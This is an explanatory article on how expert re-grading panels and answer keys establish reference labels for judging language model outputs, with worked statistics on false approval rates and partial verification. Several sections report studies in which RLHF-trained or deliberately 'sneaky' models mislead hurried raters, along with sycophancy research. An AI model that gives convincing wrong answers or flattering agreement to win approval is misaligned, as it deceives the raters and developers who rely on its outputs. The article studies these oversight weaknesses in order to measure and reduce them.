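# Expert re-grading panels and the reliability of gold-standard labels

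## What is an expert re-grading panel, and what is it for?

An expert re-grading panel is a group of specialists who judge outputs that other people have already judged, such as answers to medical questions, translations, computer programs or summaries of long documents. In research on language models, the first judges are usually paid raters with a few minutes per item, and the panel exists to find out how often those raters approved something wrong. For that purpose, researchers treat the panel's verdicts as the truth and call them reference labels, or gold labels. The procedure behind the labels, including who sits on the panel, how long they have and what they may look up, is called the reference standard. Medicine uses the same term for the best available diagnosis, against which doctors check a new test.

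Language model developers have a particular reason to want such a check, because they use human approval to train their models as well as to test them.

### Training a model on approval

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as a three-stage pipeline. Developers start with a model that can already predict text and fine-tune it on good answers written by people. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. Last, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

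Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built InstructGPT this way with a team of 40 contractors. They acknowledged that the model followed the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. They also tested it on "held-out" labelers, who had produced none of the training data and who preferred it to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers. This suggests that approval carries over to new people, but it is weak evidence that the approved answers were right. To check that, researchers need judges who know more than the raters or can take longer over each answer.

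Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three easily confused rewards. The oracle reward, R∗, represents what developers really want, such as a working program or a correct answer. Determining it typically takes several experts working without a time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training. The human reward is the verdict that developers collect in practice, typically from one person in a hurry. The training reward is a cheap automatic imitation of that person's judgment, used because even hurried people are too slow to score every output during training.

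RLHF commonly relies on the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their hidden scores: P = 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. Suppose raters compare a plain correct answer with a fluent wrong one, and they pick the wrong one 60% of the time because a few minutes is not enough to find the error. The wrong answer's fitted score is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than the correct one's, and training pushes the model towards answers like the wrong one. Ten times as many comparisons would only make the 0.41 estimate more precise. Liu and colleagues stress that human feedback is noisy and varies from person to person. More data helps with random noise, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most raters share.

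Wen and colleagues point out that if only the reward model had the weakness, the damage would be limited, because people would see the bad output and reject it. The trouble comes when people have the same weakness. In a pilot for the programming half of their study, raters checked a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so the researchers set the training reward to 1 whenever a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This crude reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the raters correlated with each other (0.63) and better than actual correctness correlated with their verdicts (0.49). A program can get the full reward and still fail on every harder input, and a rater who tries only simple inputs will approve it too.

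How much of this happens in ordinary training is disputed. Wen and colleagues found that approval rose after RLHF while correctness hardly changed. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* attributes much of that result to faults in the set-up, such as a reward model that was not given the story the questions were about, though it accepts that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar split using a different measure. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase on the baseline, and on one benchmark empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims all became more common. But those counts measure misleading language, and a response can be full of weasel words without being wrong.

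### What a panel does, step by step

Anyone who wants to know how often raters approve wrong outputs has to go through roughly the same five steps.

1. Researchers draw a sample of the model's outputs, preferably at random from the kind of prompts the model will meet in use.
2. First-round raters judge each output under ordinary conditions. Wen and colleagues gave theirs three minutes for a question about a long text and ten for a program. They collected confidence on a five-step scale from 0% to 100% and counted anything above 50% as approval, so a rater who sat exactly on the fence counted as rejecting the output.
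3. Held-out experts grade the outputs again. Here "held-out" means that their judgements went into neither the model's training nor the first round, since otherwise the panel would partly be checking its own earlier opinions. Some studies use extended reviewers instead, people without special training who have unlimited time and whatever tools and sources they want.
4. Where the experts disagree, somebody has to turn several grades into one reference label. This is adjudication, and it can mean a majority vote, a discussion or a senior colleague with the last word.
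5. Researchers compare each first-round verdict with the reference label and count the raters' mistakes.

*Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) proposes something close to this. It recommends that handpicked experts, including researchers from the relevant field when the factual content requires it, supply baseline labels after the same training as the ordinary raters. The shared training matters because if the experts worked from different criteria, a gap between the two sets of ratings could reflect the instructions rather than the expertise.

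### Two ways to count a wrong approval

The count from the last step can be used in two different fractions, which people often confuse. For example, a panel might judge 1,000 outputs and find 700 right and 300 wrong.

| Reference label | Raters approve | Raters reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Wrong | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that the raters approve, which is 120/300, or 40%. Papers often call it the false positive rate. It measures how easily a wrong output gets past the raters. The wrong share among approved is the share of approved outputs that are wrong, which is 120/750, or 16%. It measures how often someone who relies on the raters' approval gets a wrong output.

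The false approval rate and the share of approved outputs that are wrong can also change independently. If the same raters review a better model's outputs, 900 right and 100 wrong, and approve 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones as before, they approve 810 + 40 = 850 outputs. The wrong share among approved outputs drops to 40/850, under 5%. The false approval rate is still 40%, because the raters are no better at spotting errors.

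Suppose that RLHF, by training on approval, leaves the number of right answers in the same table at 700 but makes 60 of the 180 rejected wrong outputs convincing enough to pass. Approval then rises from 75% to 81%, the false approval rate from 40% to 60%, and the share of approved outputs that are wrong from 16% to 22% (180/810). A developer who tracks only approval would think the model had improved by six points.

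### Sandwiching

In AI safety research, the idea of reserving experts to check what non-experts produce goes back to "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed in 2021. She was concerned with how people could supervise a model that knows more than they do. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into an experimental design with three parties. The model is more capable than ordinary people on the chosen task but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. The experts take part only at the end, when they judge how well the non-experts did.

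Their example, which they take from Cotra, is medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, along with a great deal of outdated research and social media chatter. The experiment tests whether people with no medical training can get it to give only sound advice, without asking a clinician or opening a textbook. They are in the position everyone would be in with a model more capable than any human, except that here clinicians can catch the mistakes before anyone acts on them. The ban on expert help matters so much because if expert judgement influences the process, the experiment no longer tests whether non-experts can manage alone.

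Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version without experts, using questions whose answers were already known. Participants answered specialised exam questions, and reading questions about long stories under a five-minute limit, with and without a chat assistant. The assistant raised individual accuracy from 57% to 75% on the exam questions and from 49% to 77% on the reading questions. Published estimates of expert accuracy were 90% and 93.5%, though the 90% was an unmeasured guess at how a committee of experts would do. Even when the participants' pooled vote reached the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the reading questions, so asking raters how sure they are is a poor substitute for having a panel check their answers.

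The experiment also shows that "expert" is a relative term. On each task, the researchers dropped one of the five participants because that person, working alone, beat both the other four and the model. One seemed to be unusually good at trivia, the other at speed-reading. Sandwiching assumes that the non-experts lack some knowledge or skill that the model can supply, and keeping these two in would probably have broken that assumption.

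Later work has kept the design but has not always found the same benefits. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies, the second with more committed participants and unrestricted internet search. In both, human judges who received structured help from a model had no overall advantage over those who simply consulted one. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to people who want software but cannot fully specify or check it, and describes the gap between non-expert and expert supervision as the measure of success. A sandwiching experiment measures how far a new way of supervising closes that gap, while a re-grading panel measures how large the gap already is for raters working as they usually do. Both measurements depend on the quality of the expert labels.

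### Where reference labels come from

Sometimes expert judgement is necessary. Lay people lack the knowledge to tell whether a piece of medical advice is sound, for example, and may not gain it even with more time.

For other tasks, extended review by non-experts is enough. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) is the source of the reading questions that both Bowman's and Wen's groups used. The researchers hired online workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and had three or five of them read each article in full, without a time limit. The gold label was the majority vote of these workers and the question writer. The researchers discarded questions that had no majority answer or that most workers found ambiguous or unanswerable. Most question writers had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching, but each had only one vote against the workers' three or five. Five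 other workers had only 45 seconds with each question, and on half of the final questions most of them chose a wrong answer. The answers were in the text, and workers who read all of it could usually find them.

Programs can be checked mechanically with unit tests, which run a program on a given input and compare the result with the correct one. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021), which introduced a large collection of programming problems, includes a strict measure that counts a program as right only if it passes every test. Tests are fast, and a confident explanation can't affect the result. But people design them, and wrong programs pass when the tests cover too few cases. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that generating extra tests and filtering the problems cut the false positive rate of its dataset from 62% to 4%.

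All of these depend on human judgement, and experts can disagree widely. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examined experts who rated AI responses in mental health. On one factor, boundaries, their intraclass correlation was 0.087. A value of 1 would mean that differences in score came entirely from the responses, while values near 0 mean that they came mostly from the raters. The experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong label does the most harm. The paper notes that averaging their scores would have given each response a label that matched no expert's actual judgement.

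Disagreement shows up in the data, but a mistake shared by raters and the panel may not. Wen and colleagues warn that developers, including themselves, can be misled just as raters can when they spot-check a model's outputs. If a wrong answer is persuasive enough to convince the panel too, it is counted in the row of correct outputs, and nothing in the table reveals the mistake.

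## How did studies of misleading models decide which outputs were wrong?

In several studies of misleading models, researchers took a task with an existing answer key, such as reading questions or programming exercises, had a model attempt it, and asked people to judge the results. Because the right answers were settled before the model wrote anything, a persuasive output could not influence its own reference label. An answer key also costs less than an expert panel, but it only works if it is right and marks the same thing that the raters are judging.

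### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether RLHF makes a model better at convincing people without making it better at the task. Earlier researchers had mostly prompted or trained models to mislead on purpose. Wen's group meant to use an ordinary training process, so they compared the same model before and after RLHF on two tasks.

For question answering, the researchers used QuALITY, whose passages average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Each question has four possible answers, but they kept only the correct one and the "best distractor", the wrong answer with the most votes. The model had to pick one of the two and argue for it. For programming, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem from APPS.

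The researchers ran RLHF on the question-answering model twice, with different reward models. One, which they call the task-specific reward, learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. The other, the general reward, learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a prompt to two models and vote for the better answer. The third setup was the programming model, which was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for a problem.

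The question-answering raters were native English speakers from the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The programming raters were mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering, all with Python experience. The researchers first hired 45 freelancers and 20 students and gave each ten practice items. They then dismissed people with very low accuracy, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued, and students who were careless or submitted verdicts that appeared to come from ChatGPT. That left 35 freelancers and 10 students. Because this screening removed the most credulous people, an unselected group would probably approve more wrong answers than these raters did.

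Raters also worked under better conditions than many of the people who give developers feedback, who are often anonymous users and may spend only a minute on an answer. The freelancers had three minutes and the full passage, and the students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test cases. Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a question and $1.50 for an incorrect one, and $9 for a correct and fully confident verdict on a program. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and nobody judged the same question twice.

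The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task. Both models were right on about 100 of them, both were wrong on about 100, and only one was right on the other 50. To estimate approval and overall error, the researchers reweighted the verdicts to match the natural mix of these cases. They calculated the false approval rate only on the questions that both models got wrong.

They compared the two models on the same questions because RLHF can change which questions a model gets wrong. If the trained model had errors left only on the hardest questions, raters would miss more of them even if its writing had become no more persuasive. Using the same questions rules out that explanation but leaves a small sample. If each output got one verdict, a rate near 50% on 100 outputs has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about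 7 points.

| Setup | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | False approval rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false approval rate rose by 18 to 24 points, or roughly 2.5 to 3.5 standard errors. Raters who judged the task-specific model after RLHF did worse than random guessing, which would be wrong half the time.

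The researchers checked other explanations for the result. Between 71% and 90% of raters got worse, depending on the setup, so a few gullible raters were not responsible. The students did not seem to try less hard with the second model either, since they spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The raters' comments give some idea of why they made mistakes. Some found invented statistics convincing. One rater was sure an incorrect program was correct because it passed all four tests the rater had written, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in APPS.

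The researchers also trained the models again with the reference labels as the reward, and had people judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. This time the models got more answers right, and false approval rose much less. Both experiments were scored with the same answer keys, so mistakes in the keys are unlikely to explain why false approval rose so much more under the ordinary rewards.

### Where their reference labels came from

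Wen and colleagues describe the ideal reward as the verdict of several experts with no time limit, but they did not assemble such a panel. They chose QuALITY and APPS because a program could work out the label for each output. In their own experiment, they use "expert" to describe the raters. The people behind the reference labels had finished about three years earlier and never saw the trained models' outputs, so the models could not have misled them.

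Pang and colleagues gave each QuALITY article to two writers, who each wrote ten questions. Mechanical Turk workers then read the whole article and answered all twenty questions, which took them 50 to 60 minutes. An answer became the gold label if it received more than half the votes, with the writer's answer counted as one vote. Questions for training models had three workers and therefore four votes, so at least three people had to agree. Questions for evaluating models had five workers and six votes, so at least four had to agree. The researchers discarded tied questions. The gold label differed from the writer's answer on 274 of 7,620 questions, about 4%.

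The workers earned a bonus for each question on which both their answer and their view of whether the question was answerable matched the majority. This rewards agreement, which is usually but not always the same as accuracy. A worker who notices an unusual and better reading of a story earns more by guessing what everyone else will say. Agreement was fairly high, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

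To estimate how well people do on QuALITY, the researchers had three new workers answer each of 367 questions about 20 articles and took the majority vote. The vote matched the gold label on 93.5% of the questions overall, 97.0% of the easy ones, and 89.1% of the hard ones, which most workers had got wrong when given 45 seconds.

The 93.5% measures how repeatable the gold label is, as well as how well human readers did. When a second group of workers answered the same questions, their majority answer differed from the original on about one question in 15, and on about one in nine of the hard ones. On the 24 or so questions where the majorities differed, at least one majority was wrong or the question had no single right answer, and the figure doesn't show which. The share of wrong labels would be 6.5% if the new workers were always right and zero if the original voters were. It is probably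 closer to zero, since more people had voted on the original labels. But it could also be higher than 6.5%, because a mistake made by both groups counts as agreement.

The 93.5% agreement with the gold label came from three people voting together. One careful reader would presumably match the label less often, so researchers who used a single unhurried reviewer as their reference standard could not cite that figure as evidence that their labels were good.

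For Wen's experiment, these doubts affect the level of the false approval rate more than its rise. The model had only two answers to choose from, so if it was wrong both before and after RLHF, it had chosen the same wrong answer and only its argument had changed. A mistake in the gold label would therefore affect both rates, and could not easily create the 24-point gap between them. The level is less certain because the researchers offered the most tempting wrong answer for each question, which is also the answer most likely to be right if the label is wrong. If it was right, raters who approved it would be counted as fooled even though they had read the story correctly.

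Pang and colleagues removed unclear questions, which left 88.4% of the original set. The false approval rates in the table therefore apply to questions that have an agreed answer. People often ask language models ambiguous questions, and labels for those would be less reliable.

The APPS labels come from unit tests, an average of 34 per problem, which people wrote without a time limit. If the tests are sound, a program that fails even one is wrong, but a wrong program can still pass them all. Most mistakes in the labels will therefore be wrong programs marked as right.

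Programs that fail the tests are almost certainly wrong, so they belong in the denominator of the false approval rate. But the denominator leaves out wrong programs with errors too subtle for the tests to catch, and a student with ten minutes would probably miss those errors too. If so, the true false approval rate for programs after RLHF is somewhat higher than 47.9%.

For question answering, the label covers only the answer the model chose, not whether its argument was sound. If the model picked the right answer but supported it with an invented quotation, the output counts as right. The raters were asked to decide which answer was correct, so their verdicts and the labels cover the same thing. But the experiment doesn't measure how often people accept made-up evidence for a correct answer, which also matters to those who rely on the argument.

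### The dispute over the training

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll wrote the critique in ICLR Blogposts. They had planned to build on the experiment, and began by re-running the training for question answering with the general reward. At first they got the same pattern, in which reward rose and accuracy fell. But they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. A model that does this on two-option questions will be right about half the time without reading anything.

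Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to the code. During training, the software cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model trained in those conditions has little to learn except persuasion, and that the experiment belongs with those in which researchers induce misleading behaviour by design.

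The 86–88% figure also relies on a model's labels. As a check, the critics gave GPT-4o the full stories, and it answered 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions correctly. That is evidence that it could understand the stories, but judging whether a fragment is enough to answer a question is a different and probably harder task. Still, with about nine-tenths of a story's text removed, the figure would have to be badly wrong for the set-up to be sound.

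They then fixed the training by giving both the model and the reward model the full story. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering, where the original had answered first and then argued for its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% before RLHF to about 72% after, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment.

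It isn't clear which change made the difference. When the critics cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy fell back to little better than chance, so the missing text explains why the model learned so little. But the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the newer model or the new prompts must have played some part. The test therefore doesn't support the critics' claim that the missing information was entirely responsible for that pattern. They also take the test as a sign that the original result is fragile, which seems fair.

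According to the critics, Wen's group answered that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design, because shortened texts and limited information are realistic in human evaluation. The first author added that human judges in an earlier study of debate between models had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other sources of information to test an argument against, and that Wen's group mentioned none of this in their paper. Studying a flawed reward is reasonable, but the omission is hard to defend, because Wen's group presented their training as a standard pipeline and readers had no way of knowing about the cuts.

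These criticisms do not concern the reference labels, and the critics themselves needed QuALITY's gold labels to arrive at 72%. They re-ran only one of the three setups, because a single run took about three days on eight specialised processors. For programming, they found that the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the model towards dense, unreadable code. They did not retrain that model.

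The critics did not repeat the human study either. The study's raters had the full passage, and they still approved 65% to 70% of the wrong answers that the trained models defended. That result remains evidence of how people judge such outputs in three minutes, but it is unclear how often ordinary RLHF produces them. Accuracy alone doesn't settle this, because a model that is right 72% of the time still gives wrong answers, and the critics had nobody judge how convincing those answers were.

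### Other answer keys

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied models' tendency to agree with their users in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from a podcast and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false beliefs. GPT-4 generated the rest, which the researchers then examined. For each misconception, they had a model write one reply that convincingly agreed with it and another that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. Five crowd workers without internet access then chose between the two replies.

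The researchers labelled these replies wrong because they had asked for wrong replies, so nobody had to grade them. The labels are only as reliable as the list of misconceptions, which the researchers call a proof of concept. They recommend a larger list with more thorough fact-checking.

The crowd workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The researchers counted a misconception as harder if Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, gave it a higher probability of being true. If a listed misconception was in fact true or partly true, Claude 2 would probably have given it a high probability, placing it among the hardest items, and a worker who preferred the reply agreeing with it would have counted as fooled. Mistakes in the list could therefore explain some of the workers' lower reliability on the hardest items, and only a fact-check would show how much.

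Their measure also differs from a false approval rate, because a worker who picks the wrong reply from a pair might have approved both replies, or neither, if shown them one at a time.

In another part of the study, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses for 23 features, and estimated which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although people also favoured responses that GPT-4 had judged truthful. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) revisited the question using the same source of data and two others, with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred responses were still somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest gaps often occurred where agreement was appropriate. A reference label that ignores whether the user is right cannot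 distinguish correct agreement from flattery.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, worked on school mathematics, where the answer is a number. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, and a larger one, the prover, to write solutions in one of two roles. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the "helpful" role and with incorrect ones in the "sneaky" role. As training went on, people with limited time got better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the sneaky ones.

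A mathematics program, SymPy, produced the reference labels by comparing each solution's final answer with the known one. A solution with the wrong number is wrong, so the labels for the sneaky solutions are about as reliable as labels can be. The labels for helpful solutions are weaker, because faulty reasoning can arrive at the right number, and a judge who rejected such a solution for its faulty step would be marked wrong. The researchers also used GPT-4 to grade individual steps, and it judged that the steps in the sneaky solutions became more correct over the rounds. An answer key also makes it easy to measure how much accuracy is lost when a model is trained for checkability. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports 60% accuracy for Kirchner's model, against 80% for a model trained only to be correct.

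Kirchner and colleagues also point out that several studies of debate between models rely mainly on QuALITY, which Bowman's group used too. Any mistakes in its gold labels therefore affect much of the research on how well people can supervise models, and agreement between those studies does not show that the labels are correct.

| Study | Task | First-round rater | Source of the reference label | Weakness |
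|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Questions about long passages | 35 freelancers with three minutes | Majority of the question writer and three to five unhurried workers | Covers the answer and not the argument; leaves out unclear questions |
| Wen and colleagues | Programming | 10 students with ten minutes | Unit tests, all of which must pass | Wrong programs can pass |
| Sharma and colleagues | Replies to misconceptions | Five crowd workers per pair, without internet | The instruction that produced the reply | A listed misconception may be true |
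| Kirchner and colleagues | School mathematics | People with limited time | Match with the known final answer | Faulty reasoning can reach the right number |
| *From Preference Data to Personalization* | Conversations with chatbots | People who compared responses for three datasets | A grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid | The grader can misjudge the claim |

Kirchner and colleagues call theirs the easier case because they had known answers to train on, and they leave tasks without known answers to later work. A reply to a patient or a summary of a contract has no final number to check, so somebody has to read it and decide whether it is wrong.

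Even where an answer key exists, it can cover fewer kinds of error than judges are asked to find. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested language models as judges of answers that other models had written from supplied passages. The researchers tried to induce a particular false claim in each answer, and they labeled only whether the answer adopted that claim. The judges, however, had to flag any factual error against the passages. They flagged some answers that had avoided the planted claim, and those flags counted as false alarms.

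Human reviewers checked 25 of these apparent false alarms and found no genuine ones. The judge had caught a different, real error in 22 cases, the label was wrong in two, and one case was unclear. The true share of genuine false alarms could still be as high as about 12%, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the sample size. The reviewers also checked nine errors that the judges had apparently missed, and only six were real misses. The researchers attributed some of the other three to labels that were too broad.

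## What can be learned from re-grading only the outputs that raters approved?

When there is no answer key, experts have to read the outputs one by one, which is expensive. One way to save money is to show them only the outputs that raters approved. A wrong answer that raters rejected goes no further, but one they approved may reach a patient or, in RLHF, push the model towards more answers like it. Re-grading only approved outputs is a form of partial verification, in which the first verdict determines which outputs are checked against the reference standard.

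Re-grading only the approved outputs saves experts the most work when right answers are rare. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) considers AI-generated solutions to research problems, which can arrive faster than experts can check them. An automatic verifier judges each solution first, and experts read only the ones it accepts. They must read 1 + (1 − p)F/(pG) solutions for each right one, where p is the share of solutions that are right, F is the false approval rate and G is the share of right solutions that the verifier accepts.

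In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, raters approved 90% of the right outputs and 40% of the wrong ones. At those rates, experts would read 1.2 approved outputs for each right one if the model is right 70% of the time, and 9.4 if it is right 5% of the time. In the second case, they would read 20 without the first round of rating, so that round saves them about half their time but loses a tenth of the right answers.

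An approved-only panel gives a sound estimate of the share of approved outputs that are wrong, which is 120/750, or 16%, in the example. A developer who wants to know how far users can rely on approved outputs may not need anything else. But the panel's results can't be used to calculate F, because that requires knowing how many wrong outputs the raters caught. Nie and colleagues measured their verifier's error rates on mathematics problems with known solutions, but most people who set up an expert panel do so because they have no such problems.

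### Why the wrong share is a poor measure of the raters

The share of approved outputs that are wrong depends on the model as well as the raters, so it can rise when the raters haven't changed, or stay the same when they have become much worse. The table below compares the original example with two other models. In every row, raters approve 90% of the correct outputs.

| Model and raters | Right | Wrong | Wrong outputs approved | Wrong share among approved | False approval rate |
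|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 700 | 300 | 120 | 16% | 40% |
| Worse model, same raters | 500 | 500 | 200 | 31% | 40% |
| Better model, more gullible raters | 850 | 150 | 146 | 16% | 97% |

With the worse model, raters approve 450 right outputs and 200 wrong ones, so the share of approved outputs that are wrong nearly doubles to 200/650. The share rises only because the model makes more mistakes, but someone who saw just that figure might conclude that it was better at fooling people.

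The third row is more worrying because the raters now catch only four of the 150 wrong outputs. They approve the other 146 along with 765 right ones, so the wrong share of approved outputs is 146/911, the same 16% as before. Since approval has also risen from 75% to 91%, a developer would probably be pleased. But if the next model makes more mistakes, the raters will let nearly all of them through.

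The panel can at least calculate limits on the false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters approved. In the original example, raters approved 120 wrong outputs and rejected 250 outputs that no expert has seen. If all 250 are wrong, the rate is 120/370, or 32%. If none are, it is 100%. In the third row the limits are 62% and 100%, because raters rejected only 89 outputs. The two ranges overlap, so even after 1,661 expert grades the panel can't be certain that the second group of raters had a higher false approval rate. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) describes the same method for medical tests, where researchers plot every result that the missing verdicts would allow.

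### Adding a sample of the rejected outputs

Experts can estimate the false approval rate by grading only a random sample of the rejected outputs along with the approved ones. Suppose the panel grades all 750 approved outputs and a random 50 of the 250 rejected ones, and finds that 120 of the approved outputs and 36 of the sampled rejected ones are wrong. Each sampled output represents five rejected outputs, so about 36 × 5 = 180 of the rejected outputs are wrong. The estimated false approval rate is 120/(120 + 180), or 40%, which is what a full re-grade would have found.

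Pooling the 800 graded outputs without weighting them overstates the false approval rate, because experts looked at every approved error but only a fifth of the rejected ones. In the unweighted pool, raters approved 120 of the 156 wrong outputs, which gives a rate of 77%.

Begg and Greenes published the general correction in 1983, for medical tests. In the terms used here, it is:

false approval rate = (A × a) / (A × a + R × r)

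A and R are the numbers of outputs that raters approved and rejected. Among the outputs that experts graded, a is the share of approved ones that were wrong, and r is the share of rejected ones that were wrong. In the example, these values give (750 × 0.16)/(750 × 0.16 + 250 × 0.72) = 120/300.

Because the formula uses shares, the panel can also grade only a sample of the approved outputs. With 300 expert grades, 250 on approved outputs and 50 on rejected ones, it would get a 95% confidence interval of roughly 32% to 48% for the false approval rate. An approved-only panel would use 750 grades and could only place the rate between 32% and 100%. Most of the 300 grades go to approved outputs because errors are rarer there, and estimating a small share well takes more grades.

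### How the problem looks in medicine

Doctors mostly send patients who test positive for a disease for the definitive examination, such as a biopsy, which can be expensive and unpleasant. Raters who look for mistakes are like the initial test, with a wrong output corresponding to a sick patient and a rejection to a positive result. A panel that re-grades only approved outputs therefore checks the equivalent of patients who tested negative, a group doctors usually don't examine further.

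Doctors who examine only patients who test positive never find the patients whose disease the test missed, and those are usually the most serious errors. A panel that re-grades only approved outputs does find the serious errors, the ones raters missed, but leaves out the errors that raters caught.

Pooling without weights made the raters in the previous example look more gullible than they were, but it can also make a test look better than it is. Alonzo gives an example with 1,000 people, of whom 100 are sick. The test flags 80 of the sick people and 90 healthy ones. If doctors examine all 170 people who test positive and a tenth of the 830 who test negative, they will find 80 sick people in the first group and two in the second. Pooling these results without weights gives an estimate that the test catches 80/82, or 98%, of sick people, when it really catches 80%.

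The share of sick people within each test group comes out right whether doctors examine everyone or only some of the people who test negative. In Alonzo's example, 47% of the people who test positive are sick in both cases. For the same reason, the 16% from an approved-only panel is reliable.

De Groot, Dendukuri and colleagues (2012), in *Adjusting for Partial Verification or Workup Bias in Meta-Analyses of Diagnostic Accuracy*, pooled 17 studies of a cheap laboratory test for an aggressive type of breast cancer. The test gives a low, ambiguous or high score. In eight of the studies, patients with ambiguous or high scores were over-represented among those who had the definitive test. When the researchers ignored this, the cheap test appeared to catch more cancers than it really did if ambiguous scores counted as positive, and fewer if they counted as negative. They think the underestimate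 probably arose because laboratories had verified the ambiguous cases most heavily, and those cases were now counted as negative.

Some recent AI studies follow the medical habit of checking mainly what the first judge flagged. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, had language models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements* and used an AI judge to sort the proofs into four classes, one of them for errors. Two experts reviewed every proof in the error class and a sample of the proofs that took a different route from the standard human one. The model then redid the faulty proofs until none remained. But the experts did not review the other two classes, which held 339 of the 465 proofs in the first run. The final count of zero errors therefore leaves out any errors that the AI judge missed in proofs the experts did not review.

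Unchecked approvals can be the least reliable part of the data. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic checker decided whether citations written by language models were real, and an AI judge reviewed the ones the checker had flagged as doubtful. When the judge overruled the checker and accepted a citation, it was right in 43 of the 45 cases that the researchers examined by hand. Of the citations that the checker had passed and the judge had not reviewed, only 12 of 20 were real. The researchers then had the judge review the passed citations too.

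In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) used one model to answer questions about heart disease and another to check each claim in the answers against European guidelines. They audited all 606 claims that the second model refuted and found that 284 (47%) were genuine errors. A doctor then reviewed 100 accepted claims without knowing the verdict. Based on this review, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%).

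They call the 3.2% a miss rate, but it is the share of approved claims that were wrong. They estimate that a single run caught only 36% to 41% of the genuine errors. Both results can hold because most of the claims were right to begin with, so a checker can miss most of the errors while nearly everything it accepts is true.

### Choosing which rejected outputs to check

The Begg and Greenes correction works only if the rejected outputs that experts grade are typical of all rejected outputs. The chance that an output goes to the experts may depend on the first verdict, but among outputs with the same verdict, it must not depend on whether the output is actually wrong. Statisticians call this condition "missing at random", a confusing name because selection can depend heavily on the first verdict. Drawing a random sample within each verdict guarantees the condition.

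Researchers might break the condition by sending experts the 50 rejected outputs that raters were least sure about, because expert judgment seems most useful there. Doubtful rejections are more likely to be mistaken, so perhaps only 20 of the 50 outputs are wrong. The formula would then put the number of errors among the 250 rejected outputs at 100 instead of 180, and the false approval rate at 120/220, or 55%. Showing experts only disputed items causes the same problem, and it causes further trouble when researchers combine the experts' grades into one label.

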